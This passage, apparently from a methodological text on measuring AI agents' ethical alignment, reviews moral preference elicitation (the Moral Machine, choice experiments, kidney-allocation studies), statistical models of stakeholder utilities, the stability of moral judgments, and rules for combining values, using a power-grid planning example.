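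The site collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. They showed weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status.

So many answers make random error tiny but don't make the sample representative. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their users chose to take part and probably resemble the tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars. Like LaCroix, the philosopher John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), objects to deriving a car's ethics from a survey. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but Harris's objection has force against their hope that machines will "unerringly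 follow" the moral preferences a community settles on.

Even an evaluator who only reports agreement with public opinion needs the judgments to be accurate, and the format may have distorted them. Users had to choose between kinds of people and could not say that the car should ignore the difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose which group the car should save, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

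*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) replied that the comparison was loaded because the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, although the third could equally have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also noted that Moral Machine accidents differed in several ways at once, so users who wanted the car to ignore age could ignore it in their own choices. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results.

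Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "equally" also leaves the car's action unspecified, since a car that ignores gender still has to hit someone. They asked 102 people about nine dilemmas and replaced "equally" with a definite rule: staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between victims. 76% chose staying on course when it was the third option, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation.

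The three wordings give very different results for age but not for gender:

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a definite impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, an evaluator could safely report that most people want cars to ignore gender, but should treat age as unsettled. Awad and colleagues also report on 585,531 Moral Machine users who set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. These users still favoured the young, but their most common setting for social status was the midpoint, contrary to their earlier forced choices. Each slider started at an estimate based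 on the user's forced choices, which may have pulled the settings towards those choices.

Adding a third option doesn't help people whose values concern the pattern of decisions. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects that the trolley format turns a judgment about what one driver ought to do into a rule for every vehicle. Flanigan and Si (2026) give a mathematical version of this worry in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, proving that questions about single cases can completely miss some priorities, including certain kinds of concern for proportionality. Suppose the grid agent upgrades one district a year, and every year it is slightly cheaper to skip the same poor district. A resident might accept each decision and reject the ten-year result. The evaluator can partly solve this by asking people to compare whole ten-year programmes.

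Later work on the same data has the same limits. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters, fits 24 weights to each country's Moral Machine answers, and calculates how the country would choose in 10,000 random dilemmas. Every calculated vote is for one side, so no country can vote to leave the matter to chance. Treating countries as voters is also a choice of stakeholders, since it gives a small country the same vote as a large one.

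### A choice experiment with 89 participants

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers vary several attributes of the options together and infer from people's choices how much each attribute counts. The Moral Machine was a close relative. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, ran a much smaller one with 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students, and excluded two of them after checks for inattention. Each participant answered 24 questions, with two possible actions by an automated vehicle and a "no choice" option. The actions differed in six attributes:

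- physical harm;
- psychological harm;
- moral responsibility, or how far the person harmed had caused the danger;
- "fair innings", or how much of a full life that person had already had;
- legality of the vehicle's action;
- environmental harm.

A statistical model then estimated the weights. A negative weight means that people were less likely to choose an option with that feature.

| Feature, and what it is compared with | Serious injury or death | No injury or minor injury |
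|---|---|---|
| The person harmed is not responsible (fully responsible) | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| The vehicle seriously breaks the law (acts legally) | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental harm (the lowest level) | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Death (serious injury) | −1.15 | not asked |

Unlike ratings, these estimates put different concerns on one scale. Oddly, whether the victim was to blame seems to matter more than whether the victim died, although every participant said afterwards that physical harm should always count and only 15% said the same of moral responsibility. One likely reason is that many of the estimates were strongly correlated, which makes it hard to separate the effects of different attributes. Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several attribute levels to reduce this problem. The simplified models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for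 guessing.

The researchers' final decision rule for the vehicle first picks the action in the lower category of physical harm and uses the weights only to break ties. The main experiment never tested this first step, because no question compared a serious injury with a minor one. The researchers avoided that comparison because they expected physical harm to outweigh the other attributes, as it had in a pilot study. This was a sensible way to learn about those attributes, but it left the most important trade-off unmeasured.

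Gros and colleagues describe the weights as societal preferences, but 80% of the participants were aged 18 to 24 and only 8% travelled mainly by private car. The age skew matters for the fair-innings attribute, which concerns whether the young should have priority over the old. Participants do seem to have coped with the series of 24 questions, since the model fitted late answers about as well as early ones.

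### Asking for reasons

A choice doesn't reveal why someone made it, so Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney, paying each at least $20 for about 45 minutes. Participants first said which facts about a patient mattered. They then chose between two patients three times and explained their choices.

People who agreed that a fact mattered often disagreed about how it mattered. Most wanted to consider how long a patient had been waiting. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, while others thought fairness required serving the longest-waiting patient first. Several had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and counted waiting time only once it reached that range. A single weight for each year of waiting would misrepresent their view. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview,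 and six were unsure of their judgments. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common each view is, but an evaluator can use them to learn which views her questions need to allow for.

Workshops also let participants argue with each other. *EETAS*, by Menon, Carta and Foerster, introduced a structured game about ethical trade-offs in autonomous systems, and Menon and colleagues later described it in full for robots that help people at home. Teams of four to ten people read a plain description of the robot and invent situations in which two principles conflict. For example, if a user asks for an alcoholic drink, obeying conflicts with protecting the user's health. The teams can represent each trade-off by sliding a bar through a block that resembles a wooden toy.

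Teams then swap situations with a partner team. A team gets one point if its partner accepts its situation as valid, two if its members agree on what the robot should do, and three if they name realistic conditions under which they would accept something else. These conditions are the most useful result. A team might accept a robot that refuses the drink if users know about this before buying the robot. Pairwise comparisons would produce that answer only if someone had already thought of the condition. Because the points reward consensus, a participant who keeps disagreeing loses her team two points. The evaluator should therefore record individual views before the game starts.

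The pilot had fewer than 20 participants. Those without a background in robotics rated their understanding of the trade-offs at 2.6 out of 5 before the workshop and 3.8 after it, while the ratings of those with one rose from 3.4 to 4.2. People felt better informed, but we can't tell from these ratings whether another group would have reached the same trade-offs. Most participants came through the researchers' own contacts, so despite the concern about early adopters, 93% had a background in design and 43% in robotics. Menon and colleagues also built a version with videos and on-screen sliders for people who cannot or would rather not attend a workshop.

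Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the right situations. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose to search for them with a model. They call a situation a value conflict if every available option compromises some relevant value. Their method has five steps:

1. Developers make rough, cautious assumptions about what stakeholders value.
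2. They model how the vehicle and the people around it interact, giving each party goals, beliefs and possible actions.
3. A simulation, or a systematic search through the states the model can reach, finds situations where goals conflict.
4. Stakeholders look at these situations and discuss them.
5. Developers correct the model and the assumptions, and repeat the search until stakeholders recognise their concerns in it.

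Rakow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that overtakes a cyclist at a legal distance but still frightens her. Developers deliberately start with a vehicle that gives little weight to cyclists' comfort, so that the search finds many such cases. When cyclists see the cases under different lighting and road conditions, they may reveal that splashing water or noise bothers them as much as distance does. The evaluator then has new metrics to record. The method lets people react to concrete cases instead of a list of abstract values, but Rakow and colleagues have not tried it on real stakeholders, and the search can find only conflicts between goals that somebody put into the model.

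### Writing the question

For the grid, interviews or a workshop should come first, to find out which metrics matter, and comparisons should follow, to find out how much. A bad comparison question would be:

> Do you prefer the affordable Plan A, which survives 90% of faults, or Plan B, which survives 88% and costs $15 million more?

The word "affordable" recommends an answer, but the omission does more damage. On the two metrics shown, Plan A is better in both respects, so even the advocate would choose it. She actually prefers Plan B, because it reaches more underserved households. The evaluator would record the wrong preference from an honest and attentive participant. A better question would be:

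> Plan A costs $20 million. It gives backup power to 30% of underserved households and leaves 70% without. The grid survives 90 of 100 simulated faults and fails in 10.
>
> Plan B costs $35 million. It gives backup power to 54% of underserved households and leaves 46% without. The grid survives 88 of 100 simulated faults and fails in 12.
>
> Which plan is more acceptable to you: A, B, both equally, neither, or can't decide? Is there anything else you would need to know?

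This version gives each figure both ways because the framing can change the answer. The same difference between two plans sounds trivial as "survives 88 faults instead of 90" and alarming as "fails 20% more often". The evaluator should also vary which plan comes first.

The last three answers mean different things. A resident who thinks that any plan reaching fewer than 60% of underserved households is unacceptable would still choose B if forced. Her answer would show that she ranks B above A, but not that she accepts B. "Can't decide" may mean that two of her values conflict. Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. The Dutch experiment had only one such option, which Gros and colleagues describe both as refusing to choose and as the vehicle taking no action. Participants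 used it for just 3.4% of their answers, but it is unclear what they meant.

Extra options also make it easy for people to avoid hard questions. If a participant answers "neither" or "can't decide", the evaluator can ask which plan they would choose if the city had to build one, and record both answers. She should also try the questions on a few people first. Ten people tested the Dutch questionnaire, and several found it unrealistic that an accident could kill someone but cause little psychological harm, so the researchers removed that combination.

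## Modelling one stakeholder's values and checking the model

Once the community advocate has answered a set of comparisons, the evaluator needs a utility function that fits her answers and predicts her judgments of plans she hasn't seen. In the grid example, we already know the right function. It gives coverage a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2, which produces utilities of 0.20 for Plan A, 0.42 for Plan B and 0.80 for Plan C. A real evaluator has only the stakeholder's answers, some of which will contradict each other.

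### From answers to utilities

People sometimes choose the option they value less, because they misread a figure or because the two options are close. The standard models account for this by adding random noise to each option's utility at the moment of choice and assuming that the person picks the option with the higher total. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that the best-known models differ in the kind of noise they add.

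Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, leads to the probit model. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) gives it in this form, here for two options *P* and *Q*:

Pr(*P* over *Q*) = Φ( (*u*(*P*) − *u*(*Q*)) / (√2 σ) )

Here *u*(*P*) and *u*(*Q*) are the two utilities, and σ is the standard deviation, or typical size, of the random noise on each option. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent noise amounts varies more than either amount alone.

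The Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes noise with a slightly skewed distribution. Its formula is simpler:

Pr(*P* over *Q*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(*P*) − *u*(*Q*)) / *s*))

The number *s* sets the amount of noise, and exp(*t*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *t*. The logarithm of the odds of choosing *P* is the difference in utility divided by *s*, so the model is a form of logistic regression.

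Take σ = 0.2 for the advocate. Plan C beats Plan B by 0.38, and 0.38 / (1.414 × 0.2) = 1.34. Since Φ(1.34) = 0.91, the probit model predicts that she will choose C over B about 91% of the time. With a similar amount of noise, the Bradley-Terry model gives almost the same predictions:

| Comparison | Difference in utility | Probit (σ = 0.2) | Bradley-Terry (*s* = 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | 0.38 | 91% | 90% |
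| B over A | 0.22 | 78% | 78% |
| C over A | 0.60 | 98% | 97% |

To estimate unknown weights, the evaluator tries many possible values, uses the formula to calculate how probable each would make the answers she received, and keeps the weights that make them most probable. Suppose the advocate faces each of two comparisons ten times, scattered among other questions, and chooses C over B nine times and B over A eight times. If σ is 0.2, the first result alone implies a coverage weight of 0.78 and the second implies 0.82, so the best estimate lies between them. Even with twenty answers, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so the true weight could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

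The advocate's inconsistency helps the evaluator. If she had chosen C over B and B over A every time, the evaluator could conclude only that her coverage weight is above 0.56, because every weight above that puts the plans in the order C, B, A. Her occasional reversals let the evaluator estimate how close the plans are for her. But this works only if she reverses her choices because the plans are close. If she did so because she was tired, the model would underestimate how much she cares about the difference.

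The evaluator also has to fix the scale of the utilities, for example by making the weights add up to 1, because doubling every utility and σ together leaves all the predictions unchanged. Benavoli and Azzimonti treat utilities as ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. So although the advocate's utility for Plan C is four times her utility for Plan A, she doesn't necessarily find C four times as acceptable.

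Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that a utility function represents only how a person chooses, whatever her reasons, so using one does not treat her as a utilitarian. For example, it can represent the choices of someone who gives patients with a criminal record lower priority for a kidney because of what she thinks they deserve, rather than because of the consequences. Absolute prohibitions are harder to represent. If a resident thinks that the city must keep a promise to one district no matter what, no finite weight on promise-keeping captures her view.

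### When fixed weights are wrong

In a weighted sum, an extra percentage point of coverage adds the same value whether coverage is at 30% or 80%, and whatever the plan costs. Many people don't reason like this. In the kidney interviews described earlier, Keswani and colleagues found that 10 of the 20 participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts about a patient before weighing them. One cared whether a patient had dependent children but not how many, because they thought the suffering of one bereaved child was already enormous. The same participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. Another looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if those gains were close. Some counted dependents only if the patient or the children were young, so the weight of one fact depended on another.

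Other participants did add up points for each patient. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many said that assigning weights was closest to what they did, but they could not give precise weights.

A resident might give coverage a weight of 0.8, like the advocate, but consider anything below 60% equally bad and anything above it equally good. Her utilities are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C. B scores below A because it costs more and its extra coverage doesn't reach her threshold. A weighted sum can reproduce her order of C, A, B only if the coverage weight is between 0.50 and 0.56, but the three plans would then score almost equally, although she strongly prefers C. The fitted model would also wrongly predict that she prefers a new $24 million plan with 57% coverage to Plan A. She would choose A because it is cheaper and neither plan reaches 60%.

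A preference Gaussian process drops the assumption of fixed weights. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It begins with a probability distribution over possible utility functions. Each answer then makes the functions that fit it more probable and the others less so. A formula called a kernel sets how strongly the utilities of two outcomes *y* and *y*′ are related. A common choice is:

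*k*(*y*, *y*′) = exp(−Σ (*yᵢ* − *yᵢ*′)² / (2ℓ²))

The sum runs over the metrics, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two outcomes can be before knowing about one no longer helps predict the other. With ℓ = 0.5 and the cost and coverage scores from the example, the kernel gives 0.44 for A and B, 0.30 for B and C, and 0.02 for A and C. If the advocate first answers that she prefers B to A, the estimated utility of B rises. The estimate for C rises about half as much, even though nobody has asked about C, because C resembles B more than A.

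Benavoli and Azzimonti use the same Gaussian process with different assumptions about how people answer. One version assumes a "just noticeable difference", meaning that people cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close enough. This suits participants who answer "both equally". But no model with a single utility function can represent preference cycles, such as the one that the written rule in the power-grid study produces. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe models that avoid this restriction by predicting the choice directly from both options, but these need a lot of data to learn regularities that are built into a utility function.

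A more flexible model of a stakeholder's values also requires asking more questions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case result for when we know only that better metrics never lower a person's utility. Finding the best outcome for just two such people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of metrics. A Gaussian process needs fewer answers because it assumes that similar outcomes have similar utilities. However, a standard Gaussian process doesn't assume that more coverage is better, so a few mistaken answers could make it predict that the advocate prefers less coverage.

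Weighted sums can also predict people's choices better than the interviews suggest. Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people to compare the results of heart-transplant policies on six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. They fitted a set of weights to each person's answers and tested it on ten new random comparisons. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". For the 13 people who explained some of their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82.3%, and language models that also received the explanations did no better.

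This is reasonable evidence that a weighted sum can be good enough, but it doesn't show that people think in weighted sums. The study did not compare the weights with a Gaussian process or threshold rules. Participants also judged averages over a whole transplant system, so a rule about individual patients, such as "any dependents at all", could not be applied. The grid plans are more like these system-wide policies than like individual patients, so a weighted sum is a sensible place to start.

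*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a compromise in which models first learn a rule for processing each fact, such as a threshold, and then combine the processed facts with the Bradley-Terry formula. On data from the kidney studies, these models predicted choices at least as well as earlier models did. An evaluator can also read the learned rules and ask the participant whether she recognises them.

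### Choosing the next question

An evaluator can ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on the earlier answers, a technique called active learning. Suppose the advocate prefers B to A, and assume for now that she makes no mistakes. Her coverage weight is then between 0.56 and 1. The most useful next question divides this range in half, at 0.78. One such question is whether reaching another 12% of underserved households is worth an extra $21 million. The extra cost is 0.7 of the cost scale and the extra coverage is 0.2 of the coverage scale, so only someone with a coverage weight above 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78 would say yes. Five questions that each halve the range would narrow it to a width of 0.014.

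But the advocate does make mistakes, and she could easily make one on this question. With a weight of 0.8, she gains 0.16 from the extra coverage and loses 0.14 from the extra cost, so the probit model predicts that she will say yes only 53% of the time. If she says no, a method that treats every answer as certain will search the wrong half of the range from then on.

Bayesian active learning reduces this problem by keeping a probability for every possible utility function and choosing the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about which function is right. An evaluator can choose test scenarios for the agent in a similar way. For example, two questions might both have a predicted 50% chance of a yes. If half of the plausible utility functions predict yes with 95% probability for the first question and the other half with 5%, the answer provides about 0.71 bits of information.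 If every plausible function predicts 50% for the second question, its answer provides none. A method that only looks for predictions near 50% would rank the two questions equally.

An evaluator who only wants to find a stakeholder's favourite plan can concentrate on promising options, as in the earlier method that *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (2018) summarises. But to judge an agent's bad plans as well as its good ones, the evaluator needs to learn the stakeholder's whole utility function.

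Keswani and colleagues tested active learning in computer simulations in 2024. They created artificial people with random weights on 3 to 15 features and asked each one up to 50 questions. They then checked how well a fitted weighted sum predicted answers to 1,000 new comparisons. They compared random questions with the Bayesian method and with a simpler method that picks the question closest to a tie under the current model. When preferences stayed fixed and answers had no noise, both active methods beat random questions. The researchers then introduced problems that psychologists have found in real moral judgments:

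| Problem | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences change, 5 features | The Bayesian method often overtakes random questions within 10 to 20 questions of the change |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Both active methods are often no better, and sometimes worse |
| The person uses if-then rules, but the model is a weighted sum | The Bayesian method is slightly better with many features; with few, both active methods are no better or worse |
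| The weight of one feature depends on another | Both active methods are better if there are few such interactions |
| The person uses information the model lacks | The advantage shrinks as more information is missing |
| Noise is added after the person has compared the utilities | The Bayesian method is better even with a lot of noise; the closest-to-a-tie method only with a little |
| The weights themselves vary randomly between questions | Neither active method has a clear advantage at almost any noise level |

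Active learning did badly when the person's preferences changed late, because it had chosen its questions to investigate the old ones. The researchers suggest giving older answers less weight, but an evaluator must first know that a change is likely. The simulated people changed all at once, whereas a real person might change gradually or only on one issue.

Zilberstein and colleagues used active learning with real people. Their method discards weights that conflict with the answers so far, then narrows the remaining candidates in a way that guarantees it will finish. Participants answered about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. In simulations of the same task, 250 randomly chosen questions were not enough to reach the required accuracy. However, no participants received random questions, so the study doesn't show how much active learning reduced the number of questions people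 had to answer. The researchers also excluded people who stopped early, typically after about eight questions, and who may have had less settled views.

### How often people change their answers

The usefulness of active learning therefore depends partly on how stable people's judgments are. Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Two studies of kidney allocation measured it as the share of repeats on which a person gave their more common answer, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Instability is the remaining share.

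For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which people chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for the first experiment and analysed the 19 who gave at least 300 answers. For the second, they recruited 82 and analysed the 52 who met the same threshold. Each person could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons, three meant to be easy and three controversial, appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make these repeats harder to recognise.

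People gave the same answer to the easy cases at least 99% of the time. The researchers report that answers to controversial cases changed around 10–18% of the time, but the highest average they list for any individual case is about 14%. People differed widely in how often they changed their answers. In the second experiment, 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to a repeated comparison, while some split their answers to a controversial case evenly.

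These percentages understate how often two answers conflict. Someone with a stability of 86% gives her less common answer 14% of the time. If her answers are independent, an evaluator who asks her a question twice will get conflicting answers with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. For one controversial case, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of facts on which the patients differed did not explain the changes well either. The best predictor was how close the two patients' total scores were under a Bradley-Terry model, which the researchers fitted to each person by giving a weight to each fact about a patient. People changed their answers more often when the scores were similar. The probit and Bradley-Terry models assume this pattern, and Bayesian active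 learning handled this kind of noise well in the simulations. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the close calls, from which an evaluator learns most about a person's weights, are also the questions people answer least reliably.

The team also checked whether people changed how they decided between sessions, by training a separate model on each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of an artificial person who followed fixed rules without error agreed on about 88%, and the researchers conclude that real people change their way of deciding between sessions. The comparison does not establish this, because a real person with fixed weights who made ordinary random errors would also produce models that disagree more.

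Models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time, only slightly less than two models of the same person. The true gap between people's agreement with themselves and with others is probably larger, because the researchers trained the models of different people on all their sessions but the models of the same person on only one session each, and less data makes a model less reliable.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three of five sessions. The patients differed on up to eight facts, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers least often when seven facts favoured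 one patient and one favoured the other. People who relied on more facts also gave less stable answers.

The researchers then divided the participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. The 147 people who were stable on both measures came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them. In a group of 55 whose answers changed but whose models were stable, the importance of each fact changed little. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures considerably changed how much weight they gave different facts from one session to the next.

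The unstable people's answers were harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors for every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable because no fixed model can correctly predict both of two contradictory answers. Predictions for the most unstable group also tended to get worse as people answered more questions after training.

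These studies used imaginary patients and paid members of the public, who had nothing at stake. The larger study lasted little more than a week, which is too short to detect changes over months. Judgments might be more stable in a grid operator who makes such decisions every day, and less stable in a resident who has just lived through a long power cut.

### Noise or moral learning

When a person changes her judgment, she may have made a slip or thought of something new, so it would be a mistake to treat every change as noise. For example, one participant in the kidney interviews had said that a patient's ability to work should not count, but while explaining a choice began to see it as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

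Yet the standard models assume one fixed utility function and attribute every contradiction to chance. Suppose the advocate learns halfway through the survey that poorer households will pay for the plan through higher bills, and her coverage weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A model fitted to all her answers would estimate a weight of about 0.65, which she never held. It would rank Plan C far above Plan A, although she now thinks they are equally good.

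Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, their average or something else. They answer that it depends on why the preference changed. The later preference is the better guide if the person has learned something or thought harder, but the earlier one may be better if she has since become tired. Averaging makes sense only if the difference is noise. The choices alone often don't show why the preference changed. For example, when people came to rely on fewer facts over the sessions, they might have been working out what they really cared about or just saving effort.

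Calling a change "learning" does not require moral realism. A realist can say that the advocate has come closer to the truth, while an emotivist can say that her new attitude is better informed or fits better with her other attitudes.

A third explanation is indifference. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who regards two patients as equally deserving may pick a different one each time without changing her values. An evaluator should record this as a tie and count either choice by the agent as aligned with her. The tie does not settle what the agent ought to do, because the patients care which of them is chosen.

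The evaluator can tell these cases apart most directly by showing the person her two answers, without saying which came first, and asking which she stands by. If she calls one a slip, the evaluator can discard it. If she gives a reason for the change, the evaluator should fit the model to the answers she gave after it. If she can't choose, the evaluator can record a tie or a range of weights. People may invent a reason to look consistent, so the evaluator should also check whether her reason predicts her answers to new questions. For example, if the advocate says she is now worried about bills, she should also turn down other expensive plans she would have accepted before.

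Values can change for good reasons, so an agent can become less aligned with the advocate without changing its behaviour. A measurement of ethical alignment therefore needs to be reported with its date as well as the stakeholder's name.

### Checking the model

An evaluator can check a fitted model by repeating some questions, predicting answers to new ones, or asking for reasons.

The evaluator should repeat both clear and close comparisons, on a different day and with the plans in a different order. With σ = 0.2, the model predicts that the advocate will contradict herself about 34% of the time when she compares A and B twice, but only about 3% of the time for A and C. A reversal on A and B is therefore no cause for concern, but the evaluator should ask her about a reversal on A and C, which suggests that she misread the question, stopped paying attention or changed her mind. Boerstler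 and colleagues think that a single session can be enough when people's preferences are clear or when 80–90% stability is acceptable. They advise against using studies in which participants answer only once to set policy on grave matters, such as who gets a kidney.

The second check uses held-out comparisons, which the evaluator does not use to fit the model. She should not let the active-learning method choose them, since it favours informative questions over typical ones. Zilberstein and colleagues could use ten per person because they averaged over 26 people, but an evaluator modelling a single stakeholder needs more. If the model predicts 8 of 10 comparisons correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. With 32 of 40 correct, the range narrows to roughly 65% to 90%.

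Even a perfect model will not score 100%. If the evaluator knew the advocate's true utilities, she would still predict only 89% of the advocate's answers correctly, on average, across the three pairs of plans. An accuracy of 76% could mean that the model is wrong or that the person is inconsistent, and only the repeated questions can show which. Zilberstein and colleagues did not repeat questions, so they cannot tell which explains their result. They also report an accuracy of 91.2% when they allow a margin of error, but this figure is less informative because it counts a wrong prediction as correct whenever the model rates the two options as close.

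The evaluator should also compare the model with a simple rule. "Choose the plan with more coverage" picks the plan the advocate preferred in all three pairs, so these pairs cannot show whether the fitted weights predict her choices any better than the rule does. A better test is to offer her a plan that costs $20 million more and raises coverage by only two percentage points, because the simple rule predicts that she will accept it and the weights predict that she will refuse.

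A stakeholder's reasons are most useful for close calls, reversals and wrong predictions. They can reveal a threshold, an interaction or a missing metric, but they are a poor source of exact weights. In the larger kidney study, the people with the most stable answers relied on few facts but said that more had influenced them. If a resident explains that coverage below 60% is useless to her, the evaluator should add a threshold to the model and test it on new comparisons, not the ones that led to the change.

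How accurate the model needs to be depends on what the evaluator will use it for. The twenty answers in the earlier example only narrowed the advocate's coverage weight to between 0.6 and 1, but every weight in that range gives the same ranking of the three plans. The evaluator can therefore already say that an agent recommending Plan A has chosen the advocate's least preferred plan.

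## Combining one stakeholder's values with the metrics

Every coverage weight from 0.6 to 1 gives the ranking C, B, A, but only if a weighted sum is the right way to combine the advocate's values with the metrics. There are other rules, and each makes a moral claim about when a gain on one metric can make up for a loss on another. They disagree about the three grid plans:

| Rule | Claim about trade-offs | Choice among A, B and C |
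|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A large enough gain on one metric makes up for any loss on another, at a fixed rate | A if the coverage weight is below 0.5, C if it is above |
| Minimum threshold | Nothing makes up for falling below the line | B, with a floor of 85% fault survival and the advocate's weights |
| Strict priority | Any gain on the more important metric outweighs any loss on the others | C if coverage comes first, A if cost does |
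| Worst score | A strength never makes up for a weakness | B |
| Pareto comparison | None, except that improving one metric without worsening another is good | No choice; all three remain |
| Learned utility | Whatever the stakeholder's answers imply | Depends on the answers |

### What each rule implies

A weighted sum implies a dollar value for each percentage point of coverage. The advocate gives 60 points of coverage four times the weight of $30 million, so one point is worth $2 million to her. One point is worth $125,000 to the operator and $500,000 to someone with equal weights.

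These prices explain why no weights make B the winner. Moving from A to B costs $15 million and adds 24 points of coverage, or $625,000 per point. Moving from B to C costs another $15 million but adds 36 points, or about $417,000 per point. Anyone willing to pay for the first step should also pay for the second, which costs less per point. At equal weights, A and C tie at 0.50 and B scores 0.45.

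Yet no other plan beats B on both metrics, and a reasonable stakeholder could like it best. She might value the first gains in coverage and the first savings most. If her utility is the average of the square roots of the two scores, B gets 0.67 while A and C get 0.50. A learned utility, such as the Gaussian process described earlier, can take this shape because it learns the trade-offs from the stakeholder's answers, though it still assumes that every outcome can be placed on one scale. To check whether this flexibility is needed, the evaluator can ask the stakeholder to compare B with A and B with C. If she reliably prefers B in both comparisons, no weighted sum of these scores can represent her values.

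The worst-score rule ranks each plan by its lowest score. A and C each score 0 on one metric, so B wins with 0.4. REBAR's scoring takes minimums in a similar way. The rule makes sense when every metric has to be adequate for the plan to work, but it ignores improvements that don't raise the lowest score. For example, if B's cost fell from $35 million to $20 million, its lowest score would still be 0.4.

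A minimum threshold, or floor, applies this strictness only below a set level. Once the regulator's 85% floor has ruled out C, the advocate's choice becomes B. Floors suit legal duties and rights, where a large benefit elsewhere does not excuse a violation. Their weakness is that a tiny difference near the floor can decide whether an option is rejected. Suppose B's true survival rate is 88% and the simulator tests it on 100 random faults. B would score below 85% by chance about one time in seven. With 1,000 faults this would almost never happen, so an evaluator who uses a floor needs precise measurements near it.

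Under strict priority, the less important metric only breaks ties. The philosopher James Griffin called this relation "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. If coverage trumps cost, a plan that reaches 90.1% of underserved households for $500 million beats Plan C. Few people would accept that, although many would accept a similar priority for human lives over a vehicle's punctuality. Griffin also described a weaker relation, "discontinuity", in which one value takes priority only once there is enough of the other. A resident might want coverage to reach 60% at any price, and beyond that prefer any saving to any further coverage. She would choose C, the only plan above 60%, but would switch to B if it reached 60%.

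Pareto comparison ranks one plan above another only if the first is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. It requires no weights or scales and gives no total score, but it often leaves plans unranked, and more often as the evaluator adds metrics. If two plans have random scores on independent metrics, one ranks above the other half the time with two metrics, a quarter of the time with three, and once in 512 times with ten. The evaluator can rank more pairs if she knows the approximate weights, as she does for the advocate.

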